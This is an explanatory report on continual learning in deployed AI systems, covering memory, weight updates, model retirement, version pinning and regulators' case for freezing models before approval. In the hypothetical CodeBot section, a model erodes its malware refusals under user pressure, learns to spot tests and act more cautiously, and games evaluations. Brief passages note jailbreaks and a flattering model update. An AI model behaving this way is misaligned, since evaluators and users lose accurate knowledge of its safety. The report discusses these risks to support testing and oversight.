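# Continual learning in deployed AI systems and the expectation of stable behaviour

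## What can change in an AI system after release

Continual learning is automatic change in a deployed AI system's behaviour as the system gains experience. It is one of several reasons a system may behave differently six months after release than it did when its developer tested it. Hospitals, banks and programmers who rely on such a system usually expect it to keep behaving as it did in testing, and so do the regulators who approve it. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about how to meet that expectation. One proposal is to freeze the system before approval so that it cannot learn afterwards. Regulators of medical devices have begun to approve planned changes in advance. Some developers would rather let systems keep learning from their users, and a group of evaluation researchers wants tests of how a system changes over time.

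Most of these systems are now large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and then produce text and code in reply to requests.

### From training to release

The core of a language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to an input. The weights start at random values. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples, each time adjusting the weights slightly to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. The developer occasionally saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, and eventually releases one checkpoint as the product.

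In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing a model means no longer changing its weights. Evaluators can then test the same checkpoint that customers will use, and their findings hold until the next release. Meanwhile, the developer collects feedback and trains, tests and releases a successor. Conversations with users may supply material for the successor, but they don't change the model in service. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explanatory article from January 2026, notes that praising a chatbot for a good answer doesn't change its weights.

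A model with fixed weights can still give different answers to the same question, because the question is only part of the text it receives. The software around the model combines the question with the developer's instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and any documents or stored notes that seem relevant. The model computes its reply from all of this text, which is called the context. The maximum length of the context is the context window, which in several current models is one or two million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

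### One coding assistant over ten months

Barez illustrates his argument with an imaginary coding assistant named CodeBot, and the example can be extended to cover five causes of changed behaviour. Suppose a payments company starts using CodeBot in January. Its programmers often ask for a function that uploads a file to the company's storage.

CodeBot gives a programmer working code in a style that her company does not use. She corrects it and pastes in the company's style guide, and CodeBot follows it for the rest of the day. When she opens a new session the next morning, CodeBot goes back to the old style, because her correction was only in the previous session's context.

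In March the maintainers of the storage library publish a new version and remove the function that CodeBot always calls. CodeBot has not changed since January, so it gives the same answer, but the code now fails. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system meets in use and the data on which its developer trained or tested it. It can happen because programmers start to send new kinds of request or because the right answer to an old request has changed.

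In April the company switches on persistent memory, which lets CodeBot store information outside its weights and read it in later sessions. After one failed upload and one correction, CodeBot saves a note that this programmer's project uses the new library, and from then on her uploads work. A colleague on another team has no such note, so when he types the same words on the same day to the same version of CodeBot, he gets the broken code.

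In June the developer releases a successor with more recent training data. Uploads now work for everybody, but the new model mishandles an old billing script that its predecessor handled correctly, which engineers call a regression. A product's name can stay the same when the model behind it changes. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that on 7 October Elon Musk announced that Grok Bot, an assistant from his company xAI, would now use a model from the rival developer Anthropic and two outside media generators, choosing "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome".

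In September the developer turns on weight learning. Each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, the software adjusts CodeBot's weights slightly. By October CodeBot handles errors the way the company prefers, without any note or instruction to do so. If the developer trains one shared model on the behaviour of all its customers, CodeBot also picks up the habits of programmers at other companies. An administrator can read the notes in a memory store, but there is no comparable list of what CodeBot has learned through changes to its weights.

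Somebody decided to switch on memory in April and weight learning in September, but the individual changes that followed came out of ordinary use. Both differ from the June release because nobody chose those changes.

A programmer who notices a new answer cannot identify the cause from the answer alone, but she can narrow it down. If the change disappears in a new session, the context caused it. If it disappears in an account with an empty memory, the stored notes caused it. If the answer is the same but its results differ, something outside the system has changed. Otherwise, the cause is either an unannounced new version or weight learning, and she needs the developer's records to tell which. Barez says that companies disclose little about how often they update their models.

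### The system's state

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) sorts continual learning into three levels, according to where the system stores what it learns from experience.

In-context learning, the first level, builds up information over the turns of one session and loses it when the session ends. In storage-based learning, the second level, the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later turns or sessions. Examples include chatbot memory and the instruction files that some coding agents write for themselves. In parameter-based learning, the third level, experience changes the system's own parameters. This covers changes to its weights and to the way an agent's parts connect. One product can combine all three levels, and the second and third can run separately for each user or centrally for everyone.

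Their notation puts the levels into one formula. Let z be the internal state of the system: its weights, its stored memories, the conversation so far and whatever else it carries along. Let x be the next input. The system then draws its output from the probability distribution

p(· | z, x)

where the dot stands for any output that the system could produce. After each turn an update rule computes a new state from the old one, using the input, the output and any feedback from the environment. Write z(s, t) for the state after turn t of session s. In a frozen system z(s, t) = z(0, 0) for every s and t, so the distribution depends on x alone.

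By this definition, a chatbot with fixed weights is not a frozen system, because its state changes with every turn of the conversation. Two people who start with identical copies will end up with copies in different states. The system's outputs can also affect its later state by influencing what users ask next. Keeping the state constant fixes the distribution that outputs are drawn from, but two draws can still differ.

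Three of the five things that happened to CodeBot are changes in z that come from use: the pasted style guide, the saved note and the shifted weights. The change to the library left z the same but altered the correct output for x. The June release replaced the whole system. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude such releases from continual learning, along with fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that a user orders as a one-off. They argue that the system does not adapt continuously and on its own in either case.

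Barez, a co-author of that paper, uses a narrower definition in his January article, reserving "continual learning" for changes to the weights. He considers a chatbot that recalls a user's name to be only looking something up. He makes this distinction because anyone can delete a harmful document from a store, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a set of weights. That is a good reason to treat weight learning separately when discussing repair. The wider definition works better for discussing stability, because a saved note changed what CodeBot wrote for one programmer as surely as new weights would have.

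Some designs are hard to classify. Titans, an architecture from Google Research that Transformer describes, attaches a small memory module to a large core model. The module changes its own weights in real time when it receives surprising input, while the core stays fixed. It serves as a notebook, but it stores information in weights, so nobody can read it or delete a single entry. Frequent retraining is also hard to classify. A developer who trains on the previous week's conversations every week and tests each result before release is producing a series of new versions. But if software retrains the model every few hours and no person decides on each update, the process is effectively weight learning.

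### Catastrophic forgetting

Updating a model's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, a problem that stored notes do not have. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, define it as when "learning new tasks sacrifices proficiency on old tasks". According to Transformer, researchers first saw it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and larger language models may suffer from it more than smaller ones.

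A toy model with a single weight w shows how learning a new task can damage performance on an old one. The error on the old task is (w − 2)², and the error on the new task is (w − 5)². The model has learned the old task perfectly, so w starts at 2. Training on the new task then moves w to 5. This reduces the new error to zero but raises the old error from 0 to 9, because the training objective has no term that penalizes the old error.

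A real network has billions of weights, and many settings of them would work for both the old task and the new one. But training only on new material does not favour those settings over ones that work only for the new task.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the remedies into three families. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, in with the new ones. Regularisation restrains the weights that matter most for what the model already does. The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation, which the laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017. It trains on the new task with an added penalty:

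L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after training on the old task, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ is the overall strength of the restraint.

In the toy example, the penalty amounts to k(w − 2)² for some number k. With k = 1, training stops at w = 3.5, where both errors are 2.25. With k = 3, it stops at w = 2.75, where the old error falls to about 0.6 and the new one rises to about 5.1. No value of k brings both errors to zero. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity, and whoever sets k decides how much of the old behaviour to give up for the new.

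The remaining family of methods avoids the conflict by adding capacity. If the toy model has a second weight for the new task, both errors can be zero, provided the model can tell which weight to use. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) similarly trains small extra layers on top of a base model whose weights stay fixed. According to Transformer, LoRA works for small updates but cannot handle larger changes of skill.

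It is unclear whether any of this protects the behaviour developers most want to keep, such as refusing dangerous requests, because training put that behaviour into the same weights as everything else.

### Four meanings of "stable"

People who ask for a stable system can mean at least four things, and a system may be stable in one sense but not another.

In the narrowest sense, a system is stable if its weights, code and settings are identical to those the evaluators tested. A developer can check this by comparing files. A looser meaning is that the system gives the same answer to the same input, which in the notation above requires p(· | z, x) to stay the same for every x that matters to the user. A tester can check this by repeating the same questions many times and comparing the spread of answers. Others mean the same level of performance, so the wording can change as long as the code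 runs or the diagnosis is correct as often as before. Some mean that the system keeps the same limits on its conduct, so that it still refuses what it used to refuse, keeps customers' data private, and asks before it deletes anything.

The last two meanings correspond roughly to what Pacchiardi and colleagues call capabilities (what a system can potentially do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Testing one gives little information about the other. For example, a coding assistant may get better at finding security holes while becoming less strict about who may ask for them.

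| Cause of change | Same artefact | Same answer to the same input | Same level of performance | Same limits on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | No | Often not | Usually better overall, with regressions | Depends on the new training |
| Context within a session | Yes | Not until the session ends | Helped by relevant material, can fall in very long sessions | Can weaken during a session |
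| Persistent memory | Weights yes, stored notes no | No, and it varies between users | Depends on the quality of the notes | Depends on what the notes contain |
| Weight learning | No | Often not | Can rise on new tasks and fall on old ones | Can change without anyone intending it |
| Changed world | Yes | Yes | Can fall | Same refusals, which may no longer suit the situation |

The bottom row shows why freezing the artefact does not guarantee all four. In March CodeBot was still the same system that the payments company had bought, but it had stopped producing uploads that worked. Limits on conduct can also require an answer to change. Suppose CodeBot must never recommend software with a known security flaw, and in August somebody finds a flaw in a package it has recommended since January. CodeBot must then answer the same question differently to stay within the limit.

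### What is in use in late 2026

Persistent memory has become an ordinary product feature. Pacchiardi and colleagues count in-context learning and memory among the mechanisms "already in wide use". A recent example is Muse Wonder, which Meta released on 12 October 2026. Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* quotes Meta's definition of the model's "active memory" as the ability to "carry what matters to you across conversations". Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, told Griffin (2026) that this memory spans "days, weeks, months" (*Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*). These are Meta's own claims, not test results. They describe the model retaining details and recalling them later, which fits stored information better than changing weights.

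Some memory now changes between sessions too. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a feature called "dreaming" in May as a research preview for companies that build agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new memory store while leaving the original intact. An agent may therefore start the next day with a different memory even though no user has typed anything overnight.

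Few deployed products learn by updating their model's weights. As far as the public record shows, no large laboratory automatically updates the weights of a general-purpose model from its use. In January 2026 Barez wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached the leading models and was, in his view, still some way off. In September the newsletter Gradient Flow still found that learning largely stops at deployment (*Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*). The evidence is not strong, because it consists of outside observers' judgements and the absence of announcements, and AI companies disclose little about their updates.

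Google has published the most developed proposal. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) describes a model that alternates between use and a scheduled offline phase. Search Engine Journal explains the steps in *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. While "awake", the model holds new information in fast, temporary components. While "asleep", it takes no input and moves that information into slower parts of its weights, using previously dormant parameters to avoid overwriting old knowledge. It then generates practice material and trains on the samples that pass a filter. (The paper calls this second stage dreaming, but Anthropic's feature of the same name edits stored notes and doesn't change the weights.) In one test, the model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages in sequence with almost no loss on the earlier ones,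 whereas ordinary fine-tuning made it forget them. This is good evidence that the method limits one kind of forgetting in a research setting. Search Engine Journal still treats a release as a possibility.

Other research shows that changing weights during use is technically feasible and not especially expensive. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on a single scientific problem while it was trying to solve that problem. A run took 50 training steps with 512 attempts in each and cost about $500, and the method beat the best previous results on most of the problems they tried. But they wanted only one excellent solution to each problem, so they did not have to keep the trained model reliable for other uses afterwards, which is the difficulty for a deployed product.

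Smaller companies have gone further, in narrower fields. Cursor, which makes programming tools, retrains its coding model on live sessions as often as every five hours. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) reports that the start-up Trajectory adapts open models to individual business customers and periodically retrains them on failures in daily use. For Decagon, a maker of customer-service assistants, Trajectory studies the conversations that the AI had to hand over to a human. *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, says that another start-up, Engram, aims to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company as a long-serving employee would.

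Forgetting is one reason the large laboratories hold back from continual learning. Another, according to Transformer, is that malicious users could teach a model to be racist if every piece of feedback changed its weights. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told IBM's magazine that the industry relies on static weights to build trust. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," he said.

The laboratories may also not need weight learning. The June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* explains why they are currently betting on long context windows. New employees often take six months to become productive, so if a context window could hold six months of work, a model could learn a job without any change to its weights. The model would pass a test that it was still the same artefact on every day of those six months, even though it might answer most questions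 differently by the end.

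## What users and customers expect to stay the same

Most people who use an AI system never see its weights or version number, so they find out that it has changed when an answer they relied on comes out differently. Two well-documented cases involve OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT: a dispute in 2023 over whether its models were getting worse, and a protest in 2025 and 2026 over the removal of one of them.

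### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4, then its strongest model, had got worse since March. In July, a preprint by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to confirm this. They sent the same prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered to programmers. They first tested mathematics, sensitive questions, programming and visual puzzles, and later added other tasks, including a medical exam.

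The mathematics result attracted the most attention. The researchers asked each version whether 500 different numbers were prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. In the paper's example, the March version of GPT-4 worked through four steps before answering, while the June version replied only "No".

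Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that the 500 numbers used to test GPT-4 were all prime. A model with no skill would score 100% on such a test if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime". They then tested 500 composite numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30 because those are easier to spot. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Even the long March answers mostly listed possible factors and stated that none divided the number, without doing the divisions. On this reading, the update changed the model's default guess, and the model had no real ability to test for primes to lose.

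Their objection rests on a distinction between capability and behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which the developer does not repeat. The developer then fine-tunes the model at regular intervals, which is cheaper and affects which capabilities show up in response to a given prompt. Fine-tuning often changes behaviour, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the model has lost an ability.

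Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, a much smaller drop than before, but still to about chance. They chose their composites differently from the critics, so part of the March version's 84% may have come from numbers with obvious factors. Anyone using that prompt was getting less accurate answers, whatever had happened to the model's underlying ability.

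GPT-4's answers to 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a site that runs and marks code, passed 52% of the time in March and 10% in June. But the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, probably to make it display neatly in a chat window, although the prompt asked for code only. When the researchers removed the marks, the June score rose to 70%, compared with 52% for March. People reading the replies in a chat window therefore got better code in June, while a company whose software ran the replies directly would have seen 45 failures instead of 24. In another test, the prompt asked for a yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because it now wrote the word with a capital letter.

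GPT-4 also became stricter. Of 100 sensitive questions it was not supposed to answer directly, it answered 21 in March and 5 in June. With a popular jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals), it answered 78 in March and 31 in June. The same update made GPT-4 better at easy programming problems and broke some kinds of software built on it.

James Zou, one of the three researchers, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was improving or declining. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse at all. Willison (2023) wrote that he was bothered instead by having to build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

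### The replacement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these users had said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

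Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August, which came from only 381 accounts. About 13% described the model as part of the writer's work. One creative professional, for example, had lost a business partner without notice. About 27% described the model as a companion. One user who had named the chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For this user, a different model in the same app was a different individual. Of the posts that called the change forced or imposed, 52% mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of the others, though only 31 posts described the change that way.

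The protest outlasted that first week. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts under the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the nearly 23,000 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's manner and quality of response, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement (a post could count towards two reasons). A small language model classified the posts, and Wu has so far published only partial checks of its classifications against a human reader's. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar comments from Japanese users, one of whom missed a model that "felt warmer".

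These studies describe people who complained in public, so they do not show how many other users felt the same. OpenAI said in January 2026 that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers.

The protesters mainly missed a familiar way of answering. Of the four meanings of stability in the previous section, "the same answer to the same input" comes closest to this, if it includes tone. Some also found GPT-5 less creative or less reliable, which is a complaint about performance. Few asked to keep the artefact itself. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, under 4% called for fixed versions, open weights or other means of long-term preservation, while 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and answer for them.

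*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a preprint, tested the protesters' claims that the newer models were colder and concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. Its researchers knew of no earlier published study that had tested these claims.

According to Wu, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and in April 2025 it had already withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. OpenAI was therefore trying to reduce part of the attachment that some users wanted to protect. About a fifth of the posts that made a demand objected to interventions of this kind, including filters and rerouting. In September 2025 OpenAI had confirmed that ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model midway, even if the user had selected GPT-4o.

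OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Version pinning

Companies that build software on a model through an application programming interface (API) can keep using the same version after newer ones appear, a protection that most chatbot users lack. This is called version pinning, and it works because each API request names the model that should answer it. In ChatGPT, OpenAI chooses the version. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that workspaces move to the newest models automatically and that older ones remain available only for a limited transition.

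Pinning works only if the provider has given the version a fixed name. "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one dated snapshot. "chatgpt-4o-latest" referred to whichever version ChatGPT was using at the time, so its behaviour could change under the same name. OpenAI shut down "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026 and, according to Wu, never published a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o. A programmer could therefore still pay to use the November 2024 model, but not the one the protesters had talked to in the summer of 2025.

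Providers eventually retire even model versions identified by date. OpenAI publishes minimum notice periods for retirements from its API, and Anthropic does the same in *Model deprecations*. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, sets its own retirement schedule.

| Provider and type of model | Notice or retirement date | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | At least 6 months' notice | Can be faster for safety or compliance reasons |
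| OpenAI, specialised variants | At least 3 months' notice | Same exception |
| OpenAI, previews | Sometimes only 2 weeks' notice | Not recommended for critical work |
| Anthropic, publicly released | At least 60 days' notice | Current models carry a "not sooner than" date, about a year after release |
| Microsoft, generally available | Retirement date set 18 months after launch | Closed to new customers after 12 months |

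Google and Amazon set their own retirement dates for the Anthropic models they manage on their clouds, so the same model can become unavailable on different days depending on where a customer bought access to it.

Providers can change how much notice they promise before retiring a model. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* offered at least six months, with a qualification in a footnote. Under the present terms, Anthropic told customers on 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice on 14 October 2026 that the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o will stop working on 14 January 2027. That is half the notice its policy promises for generally available models, and its schedule gives no reason.

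Providers retire models because old ones cost money to run. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. It has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model and hopes to make past models available again some day, but until then customers cannot use the retired ones. A company that has fine-tuned an OpenAI model also loses that version when OpenAI retires the base model.

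A pinned name should keep the customer on the same model until the retirement date, but other things that affect its answers can change. A provider can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a product puts before the user's question), adjust a filter that blocks certain requests or replies, or install new software on the servers that run the model. Anthropic's definitions also leave some room for change. Anthropic calls a model "legacy" once it will no longer receive updates, but does not specify what updates an active model may receive.

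The settings around a model can also change. Programmers have long used a parameter called temperature to control how random a model's word choices are. Anthropic removed it, along with two related settings, from the API version dated 21 October 2026. Software that moves to that version and still sends a temperature gets an error instead of an answer, whichever model it has pinned.

### Different answers from an unchanged model

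Two identical requests can get different answers even if the provider changes nothing. Some of this variation is deliberate, because most products choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A developer can turn this randomness off by always taking the most probable token. Even then, the output often varies, although in theory it should be the same every time.

In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the remaining variation to how busy the servers are. A server handles requests from several customers together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the service at the time. The software may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

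The order of addition matters because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, so the discrepancies are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a discrepancy can change which one ranks higher. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may differ too.

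Engineers had often blamed inconsistent outputs on parallel processors that finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. According to Willison (2025), the lab argued that running a language model usually involves no such operation, and that servers with other kinds of chip have the same problem with batches.

Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. When the software did its sums the same way at every batch size, all 1,000 outputs matched. Morph, which sells a code-editing model, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. If that is roughly right, providers have a reason not to offer it by default.

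On a shared server, even a frozen system's output depends slightly on what other users are asking at the same moment. Nothing carries over to the next request, so this is not learning, but a customer who sees two different answers to the same question can easily mistake it for an update.

A tester therefore needs to know how often a version's answers change when the same questions are repeated. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 with 1,506 opinion-poll questions. On a second run, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, compared with 7.0% of the June version's. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than either version's own variation can explain.

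### Updates and learned trust

Users usually welcome an update that corrects an error. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied when an improved model makes things worse. They consider a person who sees an AI system's recommendation and then makes the final decision. With experience, she learns where the system tends to fail and checks it there. An update can then introduce errors where she has stopped checking.

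Suppose the old model gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 90, but the new model gets 5 of those original 80 wrong. It has fixed 15 of the old model's 20 errors and added 5 of its own. Accuracy has risen by 10 percentage points. Compatibility, the share of the old correct answers that are still correct, is 75/80, or about 94%.

Suppose a doctor has learned exactly which 20 cases the old model gets wrong. She decides those herself, always correctly, and accepts the model's answer in the other 80, so together they get all 100 right. The updated model gets 10 more cases right than the old one, but it gets 5 wrong among the 80 where she still accepts its answer, so together they now get 95 right.

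The result depends on what she had learned. A doctor who accepted every answer would immediately go from 80 correct to 90. The careful doctor will make new mistakes until she learns where the new model fails, and she may never catch up if updates come often.

Bansal and colleagues tested this on data from three high-stakes fields and found that standard training methods do not produce compatible updates. Their remedy is to retrain with an extra penalty for new errors. In simplified form, the training minimises

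total errors + λ · (errors on cases that the old model got right)

where λ sets how much compatibility matters. The new model in the example scores 10 + 5λ. Suppose another candidate gets only 88 cases right but makes just one new error, so that it scores 12 + λ. With λ = 0 the developer chooses the more accurate model. Once λ is above 0.5, the more compatible one wins. Elastic weight consolidation, described in the previous section, involves a similar trade-off, but it penalises changes to the weights, whereas this method penalises changes in the answers. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to the individual user, and found better trade-offs on average, with gains that varied widely from one user to another.

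The 2023 figures allow a rough estimate for a real update. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. This means that between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions went from right to wrong, which puts compatibility between about 90% and 95%. Someone who compared only the two accuracy scores would have missed up to half of the new mistakes, because newly corrected answers offset them.

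Conventional software adapts less well than human users when an AI system's behaviour changes. A doctor may notice that the system has started to fail on a certain kind of case, but a program written to accept only bare code, or a lower-case "yes" in brackets, still requires that format until a programmer rewrites it.

### Changes that users want

Pinning also preserves a version's faults. One of the later tests by Chen and colleagues used an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several pieces of information. With the March GPT-4, the agent gave the expected answer only 1.2% of the time, partly because the model did not put its replies in the format the agent's software required. With the June version, it gave the expected answer 37.8% of the time. A company that had pinned the March model to protect its other programs would have missed this improvement.

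Many people also want the system to adapt to them. In Wu's collection, about 2,600 posts defended GPT-4o because of the personal help it gave or the memory and shared history users had built up with it, and 63% of these also mentioned trust or a continuing relationship. These users wanted to keep the same model, but they valued it partly for what had built up through use. OpenAI responded by giving later versions settings for tone, warmth and enthusiasm, so that users can ask for a friendlier style even when OpenAI replaces the underlying model.

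The need for current knowledge is another reason to update a model. If the payments company had pinned CodeBot's January version, the June release would not have affected its billing script, but most of its programmers would still be getting broken upload code.

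## The case for fixing a system before approval

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have so far mostly approved learning systems only after the learning has stopped. The developer trains the system, freezes it and submits that version for testing. The developer can still update the system, but somebody must test each new version before users receive it. This rules out changes that come directly from use, such as CodeBot's weight learning in September.

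The main argument for the rule is that a test result describes only the system that the testers examined. In his article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez describes how a government testing institute works. The institute receives a model M from the developer, evaluates it and writes a report, and then M goes into service. The report is useful because customers get M. If the model learns from use, customers get M′, then M″ and so on, and the report describes none of them.

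Suppose the testers send CodeBot 3,000 requests for malware, and it refuses them all. If p is the probability that CodeBot complies with a request of this kind, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that p is lower than that, provided their requests resemble the ones attackers send. But this assumes that p stays the same. An update could raise it, and the earlier refusals don't show how high it could go unless somebody knows how much one update can change it.

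Documentation, investigation and replication also require that the system in use is the one that was tested. A model card, the developer's published description of what a model can and cannot do, stays accurate as long as the model does not change. If CodeBot writes a faulty payment function, an investigator can load the checkpoint that was in service that day, give it the saved context and see how often the fault recurs. If a second laboratory tests the same model and gets a different result, it knows that the difference comes from the testing. When a hundred hospitals run the same version of a diagnostic program and one finds a fault, the others can expect their copies to have it too.

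### How CodeBot's test results go out of date

Barez imagines that CodeBot passes its tests before release, refusing to write malware and following standard guidelines for secure code. Then it starts learning from its users. Some object when it refuses a request, saying for example that they are security professionals who need the code to test a client's defences. Many are telling the truth, and others are developers in a hurry. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies users, it will refuse less and less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

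This problem does not show up in the feedback. Suppose that 97 of every 100 users who object have a legitimate purpose and three are attackers. All 100 are pleased when CodeBot gives in, so their reactions do not show which three it should have refused. Suppose also that CodeBot gives in 5% of the time at first, and that each objection closes 1% of the gap between the current rate and 100%. After 100 objections, it gives in to attackers and legitimate users alike about 65% of the time.

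CodeBot's abilities can change in the same way. Barez describes it learning from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons, until it has more knowledge of how to exploit them than the evaluators measured. He also suggests that a model could learn to recognise formal, systematic questioning as a test and respond more cautiously. This third possibility is a weaker argument for fixing the system, because a model can learn the same habit in training and keep it after the developer freezes the weights.

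Continuous testing is an imperfect remedy because, as Barez points out, a model that learns from every interaction also learns from the tests, and may get better at passing them without getting safer. Testers could avoid this by examining a copy and discarding it, but their results would apply only to the model as it was when they copied it. An outside auditor, for whom one visit used to be enough, would need permanent access to the weights and the incoming data. Developers would also have no natural point at which to declare a new version. After an accident, investigators would have to work out whether the cause lay in the original training, later learning or both.

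CodeBot is a thought experiment that shows how refusals could weaken, but finding out how often they do would take experiments on real models. The argument from identity does not depend on how often this happens, because even if most updates were harmless, the old test results would not show which ones were.

### Locked algorithms in medicine

The best-known name for a fixed system, "locked algorithm", comes from a 2019 discussion paper by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* defines a locked algorithm as one that always gives the same result for a given input and does not change with use. Its examples are fixed look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. The manufacturer can still update a locked algorithm by hand. At the time, the FDA had approved several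 medical programs based on machine learning, and they were typically locked.

The definition requires that a system not change with use and that it give the same output whenever it receives the same input. A classifier with fixed weights that always gives the same scan the same label meets both conditions. A chatbot with fixed weights that picks its words at random meets only the first, because it can answer the same question differently a minute later. A regulator would have to require the same distribution of answers from such a system instead.

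The FDA contrasted locked algorithms with adaptive ones, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process. It divided that process into two stages, learning and updating. The algorithm learns how to change, for example from new cases added to its training data, and the update happens when the new version goes into use. A manufacturer can therefore let an algorithm learn but hold back the update until somebody has tested it.

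The FDA issued the paper for comment, said it was not even draft guidance, and warned that the plan might require new powers from Congress. It has since begun to approve change control plans along with devices, so locking is no longer the only route to the US market. Before the AI Act became law, *Europe's Regulatory Approach to Continuous Learning AI*, by von Mühlenen, Haase and Doorn, described a similar starting point in the European Union. AI systems were certified in a fixed state under the medical device rules, and a manufacturer that substantially changed one by retraining had to return to the outside body that certifies devices.

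### Learned and learning systems in aviation

Aviation authorities make a firmer distinction. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. In the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a manufacturer of learned AI may collect data in flight and train a better version, but must show that each new version is safe before deploying it. With learning AI, nobody can check every version, so the manufacturer would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA treats this as a research topic that may require new regulations, such as repeated certification.

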